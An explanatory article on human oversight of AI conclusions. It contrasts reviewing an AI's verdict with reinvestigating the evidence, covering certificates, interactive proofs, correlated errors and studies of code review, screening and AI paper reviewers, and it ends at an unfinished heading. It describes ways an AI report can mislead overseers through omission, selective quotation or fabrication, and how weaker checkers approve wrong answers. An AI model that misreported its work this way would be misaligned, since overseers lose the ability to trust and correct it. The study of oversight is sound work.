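# Reviewing an AI's Verdict or Redoing Its Investigation: When Human Oversight Needs the Underlying Evidence

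## What is the difference between reviewing a verdict and redoing the investigation?

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Often they are checking a conclusion. An AI examines a medical image, some source code or a disputed claim, and gives a person an answer such as "no cancer", "this patch is correct" or "false". That answer is the AI's verdict, and anything the AI supplies with it (reasons, a summary, quotations, a confidence level) is its report.

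A person can check an AI's verdict in two ways. In a verdict review, the checker starts from the verdict and the report and judges whether they are sound. In a reinvestigation, the checker goes back to the underlying evidence, meaning the images, code or documents the AI worked from, and answers the question again. Verdict review usually takes far less work, but the checker can't catch some errors that way.

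*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, treats error detection as one of three ways oversight can reduce harm. The other two are taking over when the system fails and combining human and machine judgement so that the pair does better than either alone. In this framework, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The choice between review and reinvestigation mostly affects detectability. Even an expert cannot find an error by reading the report if the error leaves no trace in it.

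### Four hundred invoices

Suppose a company gives an AI 400 invoices and a ledger of payments, and asks whether any invoice was paid twice. The AI reports either "invoice 212 was paid twice" or "no invoice was paid twice".

With the first report, a manager can look up invoice 212 in the ledger and see the two payments. She may want to check whether the second was an instalment or whether the supplier has already refunded it, but all her questions concern one invoice and she can settle them in a few minutes.

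The second report doesn't show her which invoices to check. If it is wrong, the duplicate could be any of the 400. Checking 40 invoices at random would catch a single duplicate one time in ten. To be sure, she has to go through all of them, which is the job she gave the AI.

The easy report also has a limit, because confirming that invoice 212 was paid twice gives the manager no information about the other 399. If the company also paid invoice 305 twice and the AI missed it, she will find the report accurate, but she will still lose the money on 305 if she takes the report to mean that only 212 was paid twice.

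*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the same asymmetry with a maze. Anyone can quickly check a path that an AI has drawn from entrance to exit, so the drawing works as a certificate, meaning evidence that makes an answer much easier to confirm than to find. But if the path runs through a wall, the maze may still have a way out.

### How much the checker can see

Between a bare verdict and a full reinvestigation lie several degrees of access:

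1. The verdict alone. The manager reads "no invoice was paid twice" and nothing else. She can compare it with what she already knows, for instance that one supplier tends to send its bills twice, or with how often the AI has been right before.
2. The verdict with reasons. The AI adds that it matched every invoice number against the ledger and found at most one payment for each. Now she can judge the method, and she may notice that it would miss a bill that a supplier sent twice under two different numbers. She still cannot tell whether the AI really matched all 400.
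3. The verdict with quoted evidence. For invoice 212, the AI copies out two ledger lines with their dates and amounts. If the copy is accurate, that nearly settles the matter. But the AI chose the lines, and it may have left out a third one recording a refund. For "no invoice was paid twice", no short quotation would help.
4. All the evidence the AI used. With the invoices and the ledger in front of her, she can check the quotations, look for the refund and, if she has the time, answer the question from scratch.
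5. Evidence the checker gathers afresh. She asks the bank for its statements and discovers that a colleague paid invoice 90 a second time from an account that the ledger leaves out. However carefully she had read the AI's own material, she would not have found this.

Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In 24 of the 29 experimental tasks they tabulated, the explanations did not allow verification. Most of those explanations described how the model had reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that most influenced it.

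Reinvestigation becomes possible at the fourth degree, but access does not guarantee it. A manager who has all 400 invoices on her desk and opens only number 212 is still reviewing a verdict. At the other end, a manager may have to sign off "no invoice was paid twice" on the verdict alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can put people in this position, creating an illusion of human control in which they are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

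### Whether the checker has already seen the verdict

Access is one question. Whether the checker forms a view before seeing the AI's is another, and the two come apart easily.

Suppose the manager has all the invoices, the ledger and a free afternoon, but first reads the AI's verdict that no invoice was paid twice. At invoice 305, she finds two payments of the same amount, a fortnight apart. Because she has read the verdict, she assumes the second payment belongs to another order and moves on. Otherwise, she might have called the supplier. Her judgement was not independent, even though she had full access to the evidence. For an independent judgement, the company would need a blind check, in which she works through the invoices before seeing the AI's conclusion.

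A reviewer's view can also be independent of the AI's but rest on almost no evidence. For example, before opening the AI's report, the manager might write down that she expects a duplicate or two from the careless supplier.

Breast screening in England has been used to measure the first situation, with a human in the AI's place. Two readers examine the same mammograms for each woman, and the software can hide the first reader's decision from the second. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1,119,191 women. Among women at their first screening, when the first reader wanted a call-back for further tests, the estimated chance that the second reader would agree was 74.7% if the first decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. Most of the agreement therefore came from the images, and about five percentage points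 were associated with seeing the colleague's decision. When the first reader saw no reason for a call-back, hiding that decision made practically no difference. Most centres used only one of the two settings, so other differences between centres may account for part of the gap.

A reviewer can also evaluate the material independently first and then review the AI's verdict. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for assessing documents such as research papers, in which reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. The tool then shows the two evaluations side by side, with excerpts from the document supporting each of the AI's judgements, so that the reviewer can check those judgements without starting over. This design protects the reviewer's independence but requires a full human evaluation every time, and Zhang and colleagues do not measure how many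 more errors reviewers catch this way.

### Kinds of error

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is approving a wrong verdict, as when the manager signs off on "no invoice was paid twice" although the company paid invoice 305 twice. A false alarm is rejecting a correct one. Both terms describe the checker's decision, not the AI's. If the AI wrongly flags invoice 212 and the manager believes it, she has made a false acceptance, even though people would ordinarily call the AI's mistake a false alarm.

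The two rates can differ widely. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three AI models each review 90 software patches at three effort settings. Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). They approved 71% of what they reviewed, but readers couldn't calculate either error rate from that figure alone.

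Overreliance means following an AI's output when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. Published definitions are often looser. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, counts any acceptance of incorrect AI advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also counts handing a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate. The stricter definition matters when judging whether the AI did harm, because believing it about invoice 305 leaves a manager worse off only if she would have caught that invoice on her own.

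Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it, is one of several causes of overreliance. The manager shows automation bias if she sees two payments on invoice 305 and explains the second away. If she instead runs out of time at invoice 250 and signs anyway, she makes the same false acceptance, but from lack of time rather than automation bias.

The rate at which people agree with the AI measures none of these. If an AI gives 100 verdicts and 5 are wrong, a manager who rejects exactly those 5 agrees with it 95 times. So does a manager who rejects 5 correct verdicts and approves all 5 wrong ones. A third manager, who signs without reading, agrees every time. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about accurate systems, noting that people who simply comply with one will score well without showing that they can tell good advice from bad.

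Overreliance is even harder to measure, because it depends on what the person would have decided alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that record a person's answer before showing the AI's, then count how often people switch to the AI's answer. That count includes both good and bad switches, so researchers also look separately at cases where the AI was helpful and the person followed it, and cases where it was unhelpful and the person did not follow it. Identifying automation bias also requires some sign that the person had the contrary evidence and gave it too little weight.

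### Why the choice has become pressing

AI now produces conclusions and other work faster than people can check them. The best figures come from software, where engineers submit each proposed change for a colleague to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, the number of proposed changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

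Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that the measure misses many defects. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Among those who had worked in the field before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Developers who used AI to help them review did not report less difficulty. One interviewee said of colleagues waiting on a review that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

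All of this can happen even when the AI is no cleverer than the people checking it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. The manager understands invoices, but she has 400 of them, and the AI may report on 400 more tomorrow.

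### What each field can isolate

Four bodies of research bear on the choice, and each can control a factor that the others cannot. Radiology is the best place to study independence, because two readers can have identical images while the screening programme shows or hides the first decision, and biopsies and later cancers reveal who was right. In code review, researchers can vary access by letting a reviewer only read a change or also run it, then score the review against tests. Tests are an imperfect standard, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. Fact-checking experiments can keep the claim and the AI's verdict fixed and change only the report, as in *Show me the evidence*, which examined how presenting evidence and explanations affected people's use of the AI's predictions.

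Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a more capable AI. In some of its experiments, researchers give a text to the AI but withhold it from the judge, who hears only arguments about it. The arguments come either from two AIs defending opposing answers (debate) or from a single AI defending one answer (consultancy). The researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often the judge reaches it without the underlying evidence. These are still laboratory results, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

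## Which conclusions can be checked from the report alone?

A reader can check a conclusion from the report alone when the report contains a certificate. Factoring is the textbook example. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051. The obvious method, dividing 8,051 by each prime in order, takes 23 divisions. If an AI reports that the answer is 83 × 97, the reader can confirm it with one multiplication.

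The gap in effort between finding factors and checking them widens quickly as the numbers grow. The same method could require trying more than a billion billion divisors to split a 40-digit number into two 20-digit primes. Checking the answer by multiplying the two primes by hand takes 400 single-digit multiplications. Faster methods of factoring exist, but the designers of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relied on factoring being impractical for numbers hundreds of digits long.

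Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions that behave this way. A question belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does 8,051 have a factor between 1 and 100?" is in NP because the factor is a certificate. "Can these 60 exams fit into ten sessions without a clash for any student?" is also in NP because a working timetable is a certificate. The definition covers only "yes" answers, so if no timetable works, there may be no short proof for an AI to provide.

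The AI also has to supply the certificate, because "Yes, 8,051 has factors" is no easier to check than the original question. Once the AI gives the factors 83 and 97, the checker can multiply them and doesn't need to know whether the AI found them by a sound method or a lucky guess.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 an AI answered a long-standing question about the history of cryptography, and its answer came with a certificate. Many digital signatures depend on equations called elliptic curves. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of these curves, most of them derived from 20-byte numbers called seeds. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made them by scrambling a joke like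 "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" into a number.

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee put the question to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude took under 30 minutes and found no joke. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which the NSA had started from the time on a computer's clock.

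Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes how he checked this. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, and he wrote his own version of the procedure. For P-256, one of the curves that Valsorda describes as securing much of the web, it works like this:

1. Start drand48 with the number 871696354, which is how a computer clock records 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
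2. Draw 20 bytes at a time. Treat each batch as a candidate seed, derive a curve from it, and discard the batch if the curve fails the standard's tests.
3. Stop at the 1,842nd candidate. It is the seed that NIST published.

Anyone who can run the program can confirm the certificate, which consists of the clock reading and the position in the sequence. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, but drand48 can produce at most 2⁴⁸ different batches, so the chance that an unrelated seed would appear anywhere in its output by coincidence is below one in 10³³.

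The certificate shows where the published seeds came from, but it doesn't account for the valid seeds that were left out. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no rule that explains which ones the NSA dropped. He suggests that a bug may have rejected good seeds half the time.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof is also a certificate, though specialists can take months to read a long one. Lean, a type of program called a proof assistant, can check the proof for them. A person or an AI writes the theorem and proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows logically from earlier ones.

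An AI might produce a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that passes the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, which are flat-sided shapes, in any number of dimensions. If it is true, the number of steps needed to walk along the edges of a polyhedron with *n* sides, from any corner to any other, is at most some fixed polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

Someone who can't follow the disproof can rely on Lean for every step, but she still has to confirm that Lean checked the theorem she cares about. Suppose the formal statement had set the limit at *n* minus the number of dimensions, where it should have allowed any polynomial. Lean would also accept a correct disproof of that statement, but the result wouldn't be new, because Francisco Santos published a disproof of that stricter conjecture in 2012.

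The checker reads the formal statement and the definitions behind it, here those of a polyhedron, a path and a polynomial limit. She also confirms that the file adds no assumptions and contains none of the placeholders that Lean allows in unfinished proofs. This is usually far less reading than the proof, but she must understand both the mathematics and the formal language. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) likewise says that no formal check shows that the formal object faithfully represents the claim someone made in words.

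### Checking by unpredictable questions

When a certificate is missing or too long for a person to work through, a reviewer can sometimes still test the claim by asking questions that the AI cannot predict. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks randomly chosen questions and checks the answers. A good scheme almost always accepts true claims and rejects false ones, however cleverly the prover answers.

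Matrix multiplication is a simple example. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose an AI reports that A times B is C. In a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, the checker flips coins to make a random list of 0s and 1s. She multiplies B by the list, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times the list. The two always match if C is right, and they differ at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere.

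If matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and matrix B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), their product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). In this example, the AI reports 9 instead of 8. The checker flips coins to choose a list of 0s and 1s. If the list is (0, 1), multiplying it by B and then by A gives (4, 8), but multiplying it by the AI's reported product gives (4, 9), which exposes the error. The list (1, 1) also exposes it, while (1, 0) and (0, 0) do not. Five independently chosen lists would all miss the error about 3% of the time. For two matrices of 1,000 rows and columns, five tests take at most 15 million multiplications, while recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes a billion.

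The classical theory treats the verifier as a computer that never makes a slip. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person who does, and they use two numbers to limit what can go wrong in each round of questioning:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. For the matrix test it is 0.5.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

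A false claim is certain to fail a round only if the person does the check properly and the check exposes the error. It therefore passes with a probability of at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and it passes *n* rounds with a probability of at most that figure raised to the power *n*. A true claim may fail whenever the person slips, so all that the theory guarantees is that it survives *n* rounds with a probability of at least *cⁿ*. (The paper has a third number for the chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer. The table below sets it at 1.)

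With the matrix test, the bounds come out as follows for a person who slips once in a hundred checks and for one who slips once in ten:

| Rounds | False claim accepted, at most (*c* = 0.99) | True claim accepted, at least (*c* = 0.99) | False claim accepted, at most (*c* = 0.9) | True claim accepted, at least (*c* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 99% | 55% | 90% |
| 3 | 13% | 97% | 17% | 73% |
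| 5 | 3.3% | 95% | 5.0% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.3% | 35% |

After five rounds, the careful checker makes each kind of error less than 5% of the time. The careless checker may by then be rejecting 40% of true claims, and asking more questions would raise that rate, so she needs an easier check or better tools.

The figures also depend on how many of the possible questions a single error affects. An error in a matrix product affects at least half of them. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a conference schedule that an AI says has no clashes. Ten sessions create 100 requirements, for example that two particular sessions do not need the same room at the same time. If the schedule breaks one requirement, a random question has a one in a hundred chance of testing it. An organiser who checks correctly nine times out of ten would need 332 passed checks to bring the bound on false acceptance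 below 5%. Carefully checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker and would settle whether the schedule has any clashes.

Theorists can rewrite many exact claims so that any error affects a large share of the questions a checker could ask. Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, including questions where the answer is "no". But the claim must first be put in exact mathematical form, and the prover may need enormous computing power. Zhang and colleagues describe an attempt by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) to extend these proofs to less exact claims, with one AI as the prover instead of the two that a debate would need. A computer program checks the proof and asks a person for a few judgements, which count as correct by definition in the theory.

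Zhang and colleagues did not test their scheme on people, and *c* would be hard to measure. An average success rate isn't enough, because an AI might give accurate answers in a form that makes slips more likely. They also ran simulations in which one model defended an answer and another questioned it without prescribed checks. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of its wrong initial answers without a revision, and 67% of the right ones. On a harder exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right. A stronger pair of models did better on the same exam, accepting 37% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones. None of these figures comes with a guarantee, because the chance that unscripted questioning will expose an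 error is unknown.

### Conclusions without a short certificate

In mathematics, a claim that a search would find nothing can sometimes be checked from the report alone. To say a number is prime is to say that a search for factors would find none, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate, using arithmetic that works out only when the number is prime. Invoices and mammograms have no such structure, so a reviewer has to examine them again to check a report that nothing was found.

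AI reviews of scientific papers often claim that something is missing, and some of these claims are wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had three AI models review 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and asked 45 scientists to grade each criticism. In 37 comments, the scientists said that an AI had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, one AI review faulted a study of future air pollution for failing to correct a known bias in climate models. The review quoted the paper accurately, but a quotation can't show that something is absent from the rest of the text. An editor could not have known from the review alone that the paper described the correction in another passage, with its own equation.

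Judgements that weigh many considerations are hard to check from the report alone. "This paper deserves publication" may rest on dozens of considerations, none decisive, and a checker can confirm every one that the report lists and still not know whether the AI gave them the right weight. Even experts who have all the evidence disagree more about weight than about facts. When two scientists in the study graded the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. Some of that gap arises because significance had three grades and correctness only two, but a gap remains after correcting for chance agreement. Kim and colleagues also cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same submissions. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the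 other had accepted.

A finding picked from many results can look checkable from the report alone when it isn't. Suppose an AI accurately reports that a drug helped women over 60. If the AI compared 40 groups of patients and reported only the one that came out well, the result may be luck. At the usual 5% threshold, a drug that does nothing would produce about two "significant" results in 40 comparisons. To judge the finding, the checker has to know how many comparisons the AI made, which she can't learn from the figures for women over 60.

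The old suspicion about the elliptic curves was that the NSA might have tried vast numbers of seeds and kept one that gave a weak curve. Anyone could confirm that a curve followed from its seed by the published recipe, but that didn't rule out such a search. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to exploit about 2⁷⁰ possible choices. The discovery of the clock readings leaves far fewer. Valsorda counts about 2³⁰, allowing the NSA any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates for each, and concludes that this rules out Bernstein and Lange's technique. Rerunning the program confirms where the seeds came from, but a reader also has to follow this argument to reach the conclusion about security.

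Medical researchers limit selective reporting by registering in advance what they will measure and how they will analyse it. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) examined 209 clinical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. Researchers had registered 93% of the trials, but only 5% had a registered analysis plan that matched the paper. Results that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance were much rarer than results that just met it. This suggests that some researchers chose among analyses or held back disappointing results, which a reader could not detect from any single paper.

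### Errors that do not show in the report

When a report has no certificate, the errors a checker can catch depend on how much of the evidence she can reach. There are four main ways in which a report can depart from the evidence. An AI may leave something out (omission), quote accurately but misleadingly (selective quotation), misunderstand what it read (misreading), or make something up (fabrication). The manager with the 400 invoices could meet all of them:

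| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The AI reports two payments on invoice 212 and leaves out the refund. | All the evidence the AI used, if the ledger records the refund. Otherwise fresh evidence, such as a bank statement. |
| Selective quotation | The AI quotes a supplier's email, "we received both payments", and drops the next words, "for your two orders". | The whole email, which is part of the evidence the AI used. |
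| Misreading | The AI takes an instalment for a second full payment. | The quoted ledger lines, if they show the amounts. Otherwise the ledger. |
| Fabrication by the AI | The AI quotes a ledger line that does not exist. | The ledger. |
| Fabrication in the evidence | A supplier has forged an invoice. | Sometimes a pattern across all the invoices. Otherwise fresh evidence, such as the delivery records. |

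A reviewer can rarely spot errors in an AI's investigation from its verdict and reasons alone. Quotations from the evidence help most with misreading, because she can compare the AI's interpretation with the quoted words.

Many people check an AI's sources by following the references it gives. This is a good way to detect fabrication but a poor way to detect omissions, because the AI gives no reference to what it left out. For example, a reviewer who looks up only the ledger lines the AI quoted will catch an invented line but miss a refund the AI left out, recorded two pages later.

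### Clinical trials with and without the patient data

Medical trials offer some of the most striking figures on fabrication in the evidence, from human research with no AI involved. A paper about a trial gives averages and test results. The underlying evidence is a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor at *Anaesthesia*, looked for false data in the trials that researchers sent to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020, with the spreadsheet in some cases and without it in most. By false data he meant such things as duplicated patients, impossible values and incorrect calculations, whether or not anyone had intended to deceive. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, reports these results:

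| | Trials | False data found | Judged fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

Access may not explain the whole gap, because Carlisle did not choose trials at random when he asked for spreadsheets. Until spring 2019 he requested them only when a trial made him suspicious, which happened with 16 of 314 trials. After that, the journal routinely requested them from authors in seven countries with many submissions. According to Bramley and colleagues, it also requested them whenever it had provisionally accepted a trial. In this later period, 137 of 212 trials had a spreadsheet.

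Suspicion explains little of the difference. Excluding the early trials, Carlisle's totals imply that he found false data in about 43% of the trials with spreadsheets and 3% of those without. But the two groups still came largely from different countries. Carlisle also decided himself what counted as false, knowing where each trial came from, and he acknowledges that personal bias may have affected his findings.

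Evidence from within the same trials avoids some of these problems. Carlisle used a statistical test that needs only the published averages to check whether the groups of patients were more or less alike at the start of a trial than random allocation would normally make them. Of the 73 trials in which he found false data, 61 passed this test at the threshold he used. He had also edited the paper on one trial through five revisions and published it in March 2019 without seeing the trial's spreadsheet. The journal requested the data that month. When he sorted the 536 rows by age, height and weight, he found blocks of copied patients.

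In another trial, Carlisle had the spreadsheet but missed repeated sequences of numbers until the fourth revision, after which the researchers explained that a medical student had made up the data. He judged three trials fatally flawed without a spreadsheet, using only the manuscript and other publications. One of them reported 32 counts of patients, all even.

Bramley and colleagues re-examined the trials from the later period, so their results overlap with Carlisle's and are not an independent replication. All 35 trials with problems serious enough to warrant retraction had patient data available. No other feature the researchers examined, including sample size, funding and the authors' earlier retractions, reliably identified these trials. They also applied a standard checklist for bias to all 62 trials that had raised concerns. They rated 34% of the worst trials as high-risk, compared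 with 44% of those with milder problems. With so few trials, that difference may be chance, but the checklist clearly did not pick out the worst ones. It covers how well a trial was designed and reported, and researchers can describe an excellent design even if they invented the patients.

### Reviewers who opened the code

In the study of *Nature*-family papers, each paper served as the report, and three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) checked it. The models could run programs, search the web, and open the supplementary files and, for 74% of the papers, the authors' code. Scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, how significant it was, and whether it had enough evidence behind it.

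On average, 92% of the criticisms made by each paper's best human reviewer were correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three AI models. But the models' correct criticisms were more often significant. The share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported was 60% for GPT-5.2, 53% for Claude Opus 4.5, 50% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 48% for the best human reviewers and 36% for the lowest-rated ones. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewers was statistically clear. Kim and colleagues limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and may have included more minor points.

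About a quarter of the AI criticisms made points that no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of these were correct. Criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

In 28 comments, the scientists credited an AI with inspecting the code. The faults it found included bugs and differences between the method described in the paper and the one the authors had run. In a paper on using neural networks to model electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 found that a central equation was ambiguous. The code allowed two versions of the calculation, and the paper did not make clear which one the authors had used. The scientist who graded this criticism was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so much time; some papers came with thousands of code files.

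These comments show that code can expose faults that a reader of the paper would miss, but not how often. Every AI reviewer had the code whenever the authors submitted it, so nobody knows how many of these faults the reviewers would have found from the paper alone.

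## Why does it matter whether the second opinion is independent?

In the study of *Nature*-family papers, two AI reviewers made the same point seven times as often as two human reviewers did. This overlap is harmless when the point is right, but a second check can't catch what the first one missed if both go wrong on the same cases.

### How often two checkers miss the same error

Suppose two people separately search a company's invoices for duplicate payments, and each misses 20% of the duplicates. If their misses are unrelated, the second person also misses 20% of the duplicates the first missed, so 4% of all duplicates go unnoticed. If they miss exactly the same duplicates, 20% go unnoticed and the second search finds nothing new.

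Most pairs of checkers fall between these extremes. The correlation of their misses, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures where. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they coincide exactly. The formula for the joint miss rate, the share of errors that both miss, takes four steps:

1. For each duplicate, let M₁ be 1 if the first person misses it and 0 if she finds it. The average of M₁ over all the duplicates is her miss rate, *p*₁. Define M₂ and *p*₂ in the same way for the second person.
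2. M₁ × M₂ is 1 only for a duplicate that both people miss, so its average is the joint miss rate.
3. The covariance of M₁ and M₂ is, by definition, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The joint miss rate is therefore *p*₁*p*₂ plus the covariance.
4. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the covariance is ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

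This gives:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two people each miss 20% of the duplicates, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. They both miss 4% of the duplicates at ρ = 0, and 4% + 8% = 12% at ρ = 0.5. Of every 20 duplicates the first person misses, the second catches 16 at ρ = 0 and 8 at ρ = 0.5.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of AI models and notes that the joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two individual rates. If one checker misses 10% of errors and the other misses 5%, the pair misses 0.5% when the misses are independent and 5% at worst. Testing each checker separately would not distinguish these cases.

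### What agreement is worth

Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change someone's confidence. If an AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, then out of 1,000 verdicts, 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 900 are right. A reviewer reads its reports and approves 95% of the right verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones, or 855 right and 80 wrong. Of the 935 verdicts she approves, 91.4% are right, compared with 90% before her review. Her approval adds little information because she approves wrong verdicts almost as often as right ones.

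Now suppose that someone reinvestigates each question without seeing the AI's verdict. She is also right 90% of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She agrees with the AI in 810 of the 900 cases it gets right. She also agrees with it in 10 of the 100 cases it gets wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The two therefore agree 820 times, and they are right in 810 of those cases, or 98.8%.

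The same figures follow from Bayes' rule in odds form. Before any check, the odds that a verdict is right are 9 to 1. An endorsement multiplies those odds by the rate at which the checker endorses right verdicts, divided by the rate at which it endorses wrong ones. For the reviewer, this ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, which raises the odds to 10.7 to 1. For the reinvestigator, it is 90/10, or 9, which raises them to 81 to 1.

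The reviewer is only slightly less accurate than the reinvestigator. Approving or rejecting a verdict on a yes-or-no question amounts to answering it, and the reviewer's answer is wrong 125 times in 1,000 (80 false acceptances and 45 false alarms), compared with 100 times for the reinvestigator. The two differ mainly in how strongly their errors correlate with the AI's. If *p* in the formula is the share of all questions that a checker gets wrong, the correlation for the reviewer is 0.68.

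For a second checker who is right 90% of the time, the value of agreement falls steadily as the correlation rises:

| Correlation with the AI's errors | Share of the AI's wrong verdicts that the checker repeats | Chance that the answer is right when the two agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 94.0% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 91.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 90.0% |

### What a blind check leaves in place

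Two checkers may make the same mistake because one has seen the other's verdict, they rely on the same evidence, they share training or a method, or the case is hard. A blind check removes only the influence of the other's verdict. In English breast screening, first and second readers still mostly agreed on call-backs when the software hid the first reader's decision. Two people who work from the same incomplete ledger will both miss a payment it leaves out, even if neither knows the other's conclusion.

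Checkers with the same training tend to use the same method. If both match payments by invoice number, both will miss a supplier who bills twice under different numbers. Someone who compares dates and amounts might notice. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, used a mathematical model of separately written programs to show that diverse methods make simultaneous failure less likely.

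Hard cases make checkers' misses correlate even when the checkers have nothing else in common. Suppose that 80 of 100 duplicates are easy to spot and each of two people misses 5% of them, while the other 20 are hard and each person misses 80%. Each person then misses 20 duplicates on average. Even if their misses are unrelated within each group, both will miss an average of 0.2 easy duplicates and 12.8 hard ones. That is a joint miss rate of 13%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56 between their misses. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) used a similar model to analyse why separately written programs fail together.

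*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much error checkers can share even when none sees another's answer. Fifteen small language models estimated unknown quantities. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers scattered almost independently around its own average. But across questions, the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. The models might have learned the same mistakes from similar text, the questions might have been misleading, or the answer key might have been wrong, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

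### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

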